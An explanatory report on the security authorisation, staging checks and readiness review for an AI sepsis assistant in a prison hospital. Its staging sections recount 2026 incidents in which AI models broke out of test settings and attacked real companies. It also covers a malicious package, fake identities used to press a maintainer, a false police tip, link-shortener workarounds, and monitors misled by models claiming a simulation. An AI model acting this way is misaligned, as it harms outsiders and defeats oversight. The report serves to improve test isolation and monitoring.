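AWS authorises each model separately in GovCloud, its cloud regions for US government work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two of Meta's Llama models. Models from OpenAI and NVIDIA followed in June 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

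This is likely because a new model can bring new software with it. AWS's copy of each model includes the provider's software for running it, and the OpenAI and NVIDIA models also run on a newer AWS engine called Mantle. Any such software handles federal data, so FedRAMP's scope rule requires the host to include it in the assessment. However, Claude for Government typically receives new models shortly after their commercial release, so separate approval seems to be AWS's own practice rather than a FedRAMP requirement for every host.

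The practice can leave government users with older models. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced the first two Claude approvals and mentioned the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 only as possible additions. An agency that reads about a safety improvement in a new model therefore has to check whether the version it can use has it. It also has to check the region, because AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* lists approvals for GovCloud and for AWS's ordinary US regions separately.

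### What the customer must configure

Suppose the prison hospital uses the assistant through Bedrock in GovCloud. AWS recommends that customers give each person an account with only the permissions they need, require a second proof of identity at sign-in, encrypt their data, and turn on activity logging. The hospital and the integrator must agree on which of them does each task.

AWS's activity log records calls to the model, but keeping the prompts and answers requires a separate log, which AWS's *Layer 3* recommends setting up. Without that second log, the hospital might be unable to find out what the assistant told a nurse on the night a patient died, but keeping it gives the hospital another store of medical records to protect.

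Other settings are easier to overlook. AWS sells a filter called Guardrails, which helps block prompt injection, but the customer has to attach it to the application. AWS also warns against putting sensitive information in tags and free-text name fields, because it may use that text in billing or diagnostic logs. A technician who named a test after a patient could therefore put the patient's name outside the hospital's protected records.

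Customers have fewer technical tasks with Claude for Government because Anthropic supplies the whole application. Their administrators still have to manage accounts and choose which models each user can access.

A state prison hospital doesn't need a federal authorisation to operate, but its data come under other rules, and it may hold both health data and criminal justice information. Anthropic offers state and local agencies a configuration for health data and a contract under the federal health privacy law. It reports that agencies handling criminal justice information typically use Claude for Government, Bedrock in GovCloud or Vertex AI, inside an environment that their own security team has approved.

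### What the assessment examines

FedRAMP is replacing its older assessment, Rev5, which relies mainly on documented plans, with 20x, which relies mainly on measured results. Teuscher (2025), an industry participant in the 20x pilot, argues in the field report *Automating the RMF* that manual checks at a single point in time had struggled to keep up with cloud software. Under 20x, automated tools collect evidence continuously, which makes it easier to notice if somebody turns off encryption a month after the assessment.

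The 2026 rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and Rev5 remains available until 11 June 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026). FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C in November 2026. In October, it was still consulting on requirements for a Class D pilot, so services at the High level still depend on Rev5.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) groups what 20x examines under ten themes. The host must limit each user to the resources they need, encrypt or otherwise secure information, keep tamper-proof logs, and monitor other companies' software for newly discovered weaknesses. It must also test changes to the service, train its staff and practise recovering from incidents. These measures protect patients' records from theft and make it harder for an attacker to alter the assistant.

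None of the indicators covers whether a model's answers are correct or safe for a particular task. Suppose the assistant misses a case of sepsis because it can't read the prison's shorthand, and the patient goes untreated. The host could still meet every indicator, because the right nurse signed in, the connection was encrypted, the software was up to date and the log recorded everything.

FedRAMP's rules for reporting incidents have a similar limit. They define a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier rule, which covered even a potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A missed case of sepsis doesn't meet the new definition, and neither does an overnight outage of the ward's assistant,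 unless it also threatens the data. The hospital would need a contract that requires the host to report such outages.

In August 2025, FedRAMP created a faster route for AI services without adding a test of accuracy. To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on and role-based access, guarantees that customers' data would stay separate, evidence of demand from agencies and availability through a government purchasing programme (FedRAMP, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service listed.

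A security assessment can reasonably concentrate on security, and the host could not judge a sepsis assistant anyway. But a buyer may take the certification to mean more than it does. Anthropic's page for government customers describes its FedRAMP High environment under the heading "Safe to deploy and fast to approve", and a hospital manager could easily read that as a claim about the model's answers.

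An authorisation already sets the approved use and any restrictions, so the authorising official could also make it conditional on passing accuracy tests, but FedRAMP's steps don't require this. For high-impact AI, the tests and signed acceptance of risk under M-25-21 are a separate process. Different officials may sign the authorisation and the risk acceptance, and each may assume the other has looked at the clinical evidence.

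### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes five planned uses: language model assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST changed the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. The outline was still the newest draft on the project's page in late October 2026, so agencies don't yet have a finished overlay to apply.

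NIST's overlays could clarify the model provider's share of security. They treat training data, model weights and configuration settings as assets that each need protection, and one overlay is for AI developers. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) also proposes linking NIST's controls to draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. FedRAMP's scope rule, by comparison, puts duties on the host and treats another company's product mainly as something for the host to document.

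The overlays' stated aim is still to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Controls on training data might stop an attacker from teaching a model to ignore signs of sepsis, but they wouldn't reveal that an untampered model couldn't read the nurses' notes. Even with the finished overlays, other tests would probably be needed to find that problem.

### Controls for the prison hospital

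The table shows a likely division of work if the integrator builds the sepsis assistant on a service like Bedrock. The contracts may divide it differently.

| Control | Host | Laboratory | Integrator | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | Guards and maintains the data centre | None after delivery | Inherits the host's controls | Inherits the host's controls; secures ward computers |
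| Access | Restricts its own staff; supplies sign-in tools | Has no access after delivery | Limits which records reach the model | Opens, reviews and closes accounts |
| Encryption | Encrypts connections; supplies tools for stored data | Protects the model before delivery | Encrypts the assistant's stored data | Checks the settings |
| Logging | Records activity on the service | Sees no logs | Records prompts and alerts | Reviews the logs |
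| Patching | Updates servers and the service | Supplies new model versions | Updates the assistant | Updates ward computers |
| Prompt injection | Offers filters | Trains the model to resist | Turns on filters; tests with hostile text | Reports strange alerts |
| Accuracy on sepsis | None | Documents the model's known limits | Tests the assistant | Tests it on the ward's own notes |

The host's certification does not cover the integrator's software. If the integrator runs the assistant as a cloud service, that service would normally need its own FedRAMP certification. If the hospital installs and runs the assistant on its own servers, the software is outside FedRAMP, and the hospital has to assess its security before the official signs.

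## Who checks that the staging environment is what everyone believes it to be?

The prison hospital's staging environment has to resemble the ward and also keep the sepsis assistant's mistakes away from real patients. These aims conflict because realistic notes, working sign-ins and a link to the doctors' pagers make testing more reliable but also give a faulty assistant more ways to do harm.

Somebody therefore has to check how isolated the copy is from live systems and how closely it matches them. This includes checking which model it runs, the safeguards and settings in force, the tools the assistant can use, the test data, the logs and the means of returning to an earlier version. No single party can check all of these, so each has to rely on the others for something. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind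 it.

### Isolation from live systems

For the prison hospital, isolating the copy means cutting it off from more than the internet. If it is still linked to the ward's pagers, a fictional patient's fever will page a doctor. A test alert may also end up in a real patient's file if the copy can write to the live records.

Whoever runs the network can check the staging environment by trying, from inside it, to connect to everything that should be out of reach. The evidence is a dated list of those attempts and their results. A network diagram or contract clause only records what somebody intended. The integrator and the laboratory can't run the check in a closed cloud, but they can ask to see the results before the trial begins.

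A check like this would probably have prevented four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic. In each exercise, Claude's task was to break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet.

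Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew of the error until July. Anthropic doesn't identify anyone who was supposed to confirm that the environment was isolated. It concedes that either company could have caught the error by checking the connections beforehand, watching the runs live or reading the records more thoroughly.

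Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

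Anthropic found the faults itself. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected companies on 27 July. The two companies it reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search and found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

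The September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, also revised the explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous. But the models would not have reached anyone's systems if the environment had been sealed as intended.

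The false statement about internet access made matters worse because it gave the model a reason to doubt any sign that the internet was real. Anthropic had passed on to the model an unverified assurance about Irregular's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends giving a model instructions about boundaries instead of claims about the environment. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains correct even if somebody has left a connection open.

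Anthropic also admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is isolated, state what is in scope, and confirm that the model can complete the task by permitted means. It also asks them to monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic has applied the same practices to its own tests.

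A model may escape even a correctly sealed environment. The OpenAI models that prompted Anthropic's review had found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped through it and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic therefore wants testers to first let the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision and ideally with a second sealed environment around it. This is probably excessive for a sepsis assistant that can only read notes and send alerts, but it would be more reasonable for an assistant that can write and run its own software.

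### A connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, knew that its test environment was connected to the internet. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise in its own research environment. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

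In 10 of the 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

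AISI had chosen to give the tests internet access, so nobody had to confirm that it was closed, and the barrier between the tests and the institute's other systems held. The weakness was in the original decision, because AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Some faulty prompts also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the model had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds.

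AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring of the exercise itself might have caught the behaviour sooner, but the institute had none.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of its work. Internet access now needs a specific justification. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) later set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

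AISI called its case one of several across the sector. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported the same of Google in September.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The test used the live internet by design, so there was no isolation for anyone to confirm. The model's instructions were meant to keep it from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of these instructions, which told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

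On 18 July, the model reached a police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form as if it might have information. Anthropic discovered this ten weeks later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

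The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in their records only after Anthropic called. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The harm was small, but the police had never agreed to be part of a test and had no reason to suspect one was under way. When a test can reach outsiders, the organisation running it has to watch for effects on them.

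Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases, including some in which Claude got around a fee or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A staging trial should therefore include tasks that the assistant cannot complete, so testers can see what it does next.

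### The model, its safeguards and its tools

In the closed government cloud, the host holds the model's files, so it has to compare their hash with the laboratory's. The hospital can ask for a record of the comparison. A hospital that uses the model as a service has no files to compare, so it depends on the version name the host reports. It can also run the same test cases in staging and on the live service. Small differences are normal, because a language model may answer the same question differently, but a large difference suggests that the versions or settings don't match.

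A government cloud may offer only older models, so the integrator can easily test the wrong version. If it develops its assistant on the laboratory's newest model, the hospital may receive accuracy figures for a model it doesn't have. The integrator might assume the host had updated the model, and the host would have no reason to know which version the integrator had tested.

The safety stack, meaning the classifiers, filters and monitoring around a model, needs its own check. Testers sometimes remove it on purpose, as Anthropic and AISI did to measure what the models could do without it. Tests by Anthropic suggest that the cyber filters supplied with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. A trial without filters therefore doesn't show how a product with filters will behave. For a hospital, it would be more dangerous to try out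 a filtered version and then put an unfiltered one on the ward.

The integrator can supply a list of the safeguards and settings in both environments. Hospital staff can then test the list by sending a few inputs that a filter should block, such as a scanned letter containing a prompt injection. The laboratory usually can't confirm any of this for a delivered copy. If the host offers a filter that the customer has to attach, the host may assume the integrator has attached it, while the integrator assumes it is on by default.

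An assistant acts through tools, such as functions that open a record or send an alert. The integrator knows which tools it built in, and the hospital's access administrator can see what the assistant's account is allowed to do. The administrator should sign in with that account and try something forbidden, such as changing a prescription. The best evidence is a log entry showing that the system refused.

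Telling the model not to use a tool is weaker protection than removing the tool. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's November 2026 guidance on tests of AI for cybersecurity work, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke. In the case of the false tip, for example, Anthropic had listed several forbidden actions but left one out. The omission would not have mattered if its software had blocked the model from submitting any form.

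### Data, logs and the way back

Only the hospital can judge whether the test data resemble its patients' records. The integrator can check that the records are in the right format, but it doesn't know that the night nurses leave out the time of a reading or use their own shorthand. A senior nurse could compare a sample of test notes with recent notes from the ward and write down the differences. Without that comparison, the assistant may pass a test that uses only another hospital's notes, because the integrator supplied its standard test records and expected the hospital to add local ones, while the hospital assumed the standard set was enough.

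Somebody can check the logs by sending one made-up patient through the whole system and then looking for a record of each step: the note, the prompt, the model's answer, the alert and the nurse's response. The host can supply records of activity on its service and the integrator can supply the prompts and alerts, but the hospital has to confirm that the two sets fit together.

Somebody also has to read the logs. Anthropic had records of all four break-ins, but it generally reviewed only a sample of its logs, and only afterwards, so the earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Automated monitoring helps only if it has the right information. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they wrongly classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor that also checks network traffic against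 a list of permitted connections is less likely to make this mistake.

Finally, the parties have to show that they can roll back, either to an earlier version of the assistant or to working without it. The host can restore the old software, the integrator knows which settings belong to it, and the hospital can time how long the ward has to wait. A timed rehearsal is better evidence than a written plan because it could reveal, for example, that the host kept the old model but the integrator deleted the settings it needs. The Australian guidance also recommends testing the emergency shutdown before anyone needs it.

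A good rollback plan doesn't make up for poor isolation, because a rollback affects only the parties' own systems. By the time the software registry removed Mythos 5's malicious package, 15 outside systems had already run it. Similarly, restoring last week's version of the assistant won't recall a message that has already reached a doctor.

### Staging inside a closed institution

The staging environment and the ward may both run in the same air-gapped cloud and use the same sign-in system and pagers. The air gap doesn't separate them from each other, but staff may take it as proof that a trial is safe even when the nearest live system is on the same network.

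Privacy or security rules may also keep real patient records out of staging. Made-up records are safer, but they reflect their author's assumptions about patients. An engineer who has never worked in a prison will probably write tidy notes in full sentences, with every temperature filled in, and the assistant will read them easily. The hospital could instead ask its own nurses to write up fictional patients in their usual shorthand. If the rules allow it, it could also use old records inside the closed cloud, with the same protection as live ones. Removing names does not always make these records anonymous, because a note about an unusual injury on a known date may still identify the patient.

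If the integrator's engineers can't access the staging environment, they can still write the test procedure, but hospital staff have to carry it out, and a security officer may have to approve the results before they are released. The engineers can learn very little from a result such as "14 alerts missed" if they can't see the notes. The hospital and integrator should agree beforehand on what can be released, perhaps a list of the abbreviations that caused trouble, with all patient information removed.

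A closed cloud also makes hidden faults harder to find later. Anthropic could search for the four break-ins because it held the records of the tests. Irregular and the two affected companies that Anthropic first reached had not noticed them. If the prison hospital ran a similar trial in the closed cloud, the laboratory could not search the records, even after learning that the same model had misbehaved elsewhere. The hospital or the host would have to search them, and would first have to learn that there was something to look for.

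### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the staging environment as a test. This can make its behaviour worse, although many people worry that models will behave better when they think someone is checking. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

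Hsu and Arnesen then tried to find out why. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. For example, a model might mistake a locked file for a puzzle to solve, when the testers wanted to see whether it would leave the file alone.

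Other evidence also makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real networks. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better in their follow-up tests of the July incident. The possible explanations are better training and recognition of the test.

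Models may be recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's figures for its automated audits. In 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with access to the model's internal workings linked recognition of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic didn't estimate whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so a deployer can't correct for it.

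A model's claim that it is in a simulation is not a good reason to dismiss its behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the sepsis assistant sends a message it shouldn't in staging, the hospital should investigate, even if the log mentions test patients.

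These studies concern models that carry out long tasks or attack computer systems, so they don't show that a model would read a blood result differently when it is being tested. They matter more if the hospital later lets the assistant order medical tests or message other departments. Realistic names and times in the made-up records would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than a patient called "Test One" would. If privacy rules allow, the hospital could also run the assistant on live notes for a few weeks, with its alerts hidden from staff, and compare the results with those from staging. That would reveal differences in the data as well as in the model's behaviour.

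### A verification record for the prison hospital

The hospital can put these checks into a single record. Each line needs one owner, listed by name and job title. The owner may delegate the work but has to see the evidence before signing. The table applies to an assistant that runs in the closed government cloud, where the integrator's staff cannot enter.

| What must be true | Owner | Evidence | Check again |
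|---|---|---|---|
| The copy cannot reach live records or pagers | Hospital network manager | Dated log of failed attempts to connect | Before each round of tests |
| The copy cannot reach outside networks | Host's infrastructure lead | Dated log of failed attempts to connect | Before each round of tests |
| The model is the version intended for the ward | Host's platform administrator | Hash comparison, signed and dated | After any delivery |
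| The safety stack and settings match those planned for the ward | Integrator's release manager | List of settings; results of inputs that the filters should block | After any change of settings |
| The assistant can use only the tools it needs | Hospital access administrator | Log of refused actions | After any change to tools or accounts |
| The test notes resemble the ward's notes | Senior ward nurse | Written comparison of samples, including night notes and shorthand | When the ward changes its forms |
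| The logs are complete and somebody is watching them | Hospital security lead | One made-up patient traced from note to response; monitoring rota | Before each round of tests |
| The ward can return to the earlier version or work without the assistant | Host's operations lead | Timed rehearsal with the integrator's old settings and ward staff | Before each new version |

The hospital's clinical safety lead should keep the record and stop the trial if a line is blank or out of date. The people who later decide whether the assistant is ready will need the record as well as the test results.

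## Who decides that the system is ready for real use?

After staging, the prison hospital has test results, a record of the test conditions and probably a list of unfixed faults. The hospital then decides through a readiness review whether nurses should start relying on the sepsis assistant. The integrator can declare its product finished but not the ward ready, because it doesn't control the night rota or the nurses' training.

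### How a readiness review works

The US Department of Energy uses such reviews before it lets its more hazardous nuclear facilities start or restart. Private contractors run many of these facilities, so the rules must specify who checks whom. The department's current order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), has all the parts a hospital would need.

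The review has prerequisites. Before it begins, the contractor must finish its procedures, training and equipment tests, or get approval for a documented temporary measure that covers whatever is missing. Otherwise the reviewers would spend their time finding faults that the contractor should have found itself. In an older version of the order, the Department of Energy stressed that the reviews were "not intended to be tools of line management to achieve readiness".

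A federal review normally takes three weeks, with one spent reading documents, one on site and one writing the report. On site, the team interviews staff, watches them work and may run drills. It has to judge what staff know from examination results, observation and interviews, not from training certificates alone.

The order lists the criteria as core requirements, and the contractor must justify leaving any out. Some concern radiation or nuclear material, but others would suit a hospital with little change. For example, there must be enough qualified people, staff must use only the latest version of each procedure, and they must have practised for emergencies.

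Almost every system has some open faults when the review ends. The order sorts them into pre-start findings, which the contractor must fix before work begins, and post-start findings, which can wait if there is an approved plan to correct them. If the sepsis assistant can't read the night nurses' shorthand, that is a pre-start finding, while a misspelt label on the alert screen is a post-start finding. As the launch date approaches, a project manager will be tempted to move faults from the first group to the second, so somebody outside the project should do the sorting.

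The reviewers give an opinion, and a team member who disagrees can add a minority opinion to the report. A named official makes the decision and signs a memorandum allowing the work to start. For the first startup of a reactor, that official is the Secretary of Energy or a delegate.

The person who signs off on the system must be able to refuse. Suppose the hospital has already cancelled the agency nurses who made extra observation rounds, because the assistant was meant to replace them. A refusal would leave the ward with neither the nurses nor the assistant, so the medical director would be under great pressure to approve the assistant. The hospital should keep the nurses, and the money to pay them, until the director has decided.

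### Why the provider's tests do not settle the matter

Suppose the integrator tested the assistant honestly and carefully, and found that it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have sepsis (90% sensitivity) and correctly gives no alert for 95 of every 100 who don't (95% specificity). How far a nurse can trust an alert still depends on how common sepsis is on the ward.

| Out of 10,000 patients | If 10% have sepsis | If 1% have sepsis |
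|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alerts (90% of these) | 900 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alerts (5% of these) | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 900 of 1,350, or about 67% | 90 of 585, or about 15% |

In general, if *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, the share of alerts that are true is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

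The software is the same in both columns. If the integrator tested it in an intensive care unit, where sepsis is common, two in three alerts were true. On a prison ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, nurses would see more than five false alerts for each true one and might well start to ignore the alerts. For two-thirds of alerts to be true on the ward, the specificity would have to rise above 99.5%.

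The assistant could still be fit for the ward with a figure of 15%, because a false alert may take ten minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed case can kill a patient. The second ward also gets fewer alerts in total, but the hospital has to work out whether its night staff can check them all. The integrator can't do this calculation alone, because only the hospital knows how many of its patients develop sepsis and how many nurses work at night. The calculation also assumes that the integrator's figures for sensitivity and specificity hold on the ward, and the nurses' shorthand could lower both.

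The hospital's own tests have limits too. Suppose it sends 300 made-up patients through the staging environment and every alert reaches the right nurse. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not rates just below that. If the assistant sent 200 alerts a month, about two could still fail to reach the right nurse.

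As a rule of thumb, after a run with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. To bring that rate down to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other. The hospital would learn much less from 300 tidy notes written by the same engineer than from 300 notes written by different nurses.

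The hospital has even fewer records for measuring missed sepsis, because only patients with sepsis count. If 1% of patients have it, 300 real records would include about three cases. If the hospital collected 30 old cases and the assistant flagged 27, the result would match the integrator's 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 98%. A small hospital therefore still needs the integrator's larger study for a precise estimate. The hospital's own tests are better suited to finding local faults, such as a series of misses that all involve the same abbreviation.

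### Nuclear facilities: one review instead of two

For years, the Department of Energy required two readiness reviews before a nuclear facility could start or restart. Under its previous order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), the contractor first reviewed its own readiness and certified in a memorandum that it was ready. Federal managers verified this and recommended going ahead, and a separate federal team then carried out its own review. The two reviews could run in parallel only in limited circumstances. Nobody could approve the start until the pre-start findings from both were resolved.

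The order that replaced it on 5 August 2026 requires either a contractor review or a federal one, depending on who has the authority to approve the start. A federal official approves the start of a new facility, or a restart after the department has shut a facility down for safety reasons, and a federal team does the review. A senior contractor official approves a restart after a shutdown of more than two years or a major modification, and the contractor does the review, but the department must agree to the review plan.

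The new order also drops the least hazardous of the three categories the old one covered. On federal teams, the leader still may not assess work they are directly responsible for, but other members now have to avoid doing so only as far as possible.

The change was part of a larger effort, which ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) says is meant to reduce burdensome processes so that scientists and engineers can spend more time on their main work. The first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), which says this doesn't weaken the Department of Energy's commitment to safety. The department's nuclear energy office had already issued its own order for the two higher hazard categories, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category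 1 and 2* (2025).

It is too early to know whether safety has suffered. Some sites may not have changed yet, because requirements already in a contract stay in force until somebody modifies it.

A nuclear contractor also operates the facility, so it is more like the hospital than the integrator. The federal team is closest to an outside evaluator. If the old order applied to the prison hospital, the hospital would review itself and then outsiders would check. The new order would in many cases let the hospital approve the result of its own review.

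### Weapons: testing without the maker's staff

US defence law separates developmental testing, which checks whether a weapon meets its technical specification, from operational testing, which checks whether ordinary military users can make it work in realistic conditions. The contractor usually takes part in developmental testing. But for major weapon programmes, section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, as it stood on 12 November 2026, bars the system contractor's employees from being involved in conducting the operational test required before full production.

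The one exception is that the contractor's staff may take part to the extent that the military plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. The same principle would work well in the prison hospital. If the integrator's engineers won't be on the ward at night, they shouldn't stand beside the nurses during the trial and explain each alert.

A contractor that helped develop the system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance in the operational test. An assessment based only on simulation or programme documents doesn't count as an operational test. By that standard, the hospital's trial with made-up notes wouldn't count, though running the assistant on live notes with its alerts hidden would come closer.

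The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, approves a weapon's test plan in writing before testing begins. Afterwards the Director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department can't make a final decision on full production until Congress has received the report in the same form as the Secretary did. The Director has no veto, so the department may go ahead after a bad report. It may even put a weapon into use before the report is finished. The Director's influence comes mainly from reporting the findings to Congress.

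The law is unchanged, but the office that carries it out is much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that the office had redundant functions, not required by law, that slowed the deployment of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

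Opinions differ on how much damage the cuts did. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not be affected. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, titled its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The office itself reported in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations.

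The best evidence is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the reorganisation by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The testing office had lost many of the action officers who assess individual weapons, and GAO concluded that this had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. Each remaining officer has more to read, so a weak test plan is more likely to pass unnoticed, though this doesn't prove that a bad weapon has got through.

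Section 4171 covers major weapon programmes, so it probably doesn't apply to a language model supplied for analysis or office work. The department evaluates Claude through a different process.

### English hospitals: a standard for each side

England's National Health Service (NHS) has the closest match to the division between provider and deployer. It has two standards for managing clinical risk, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* explains that both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that both sides must assess the risks of the same product.

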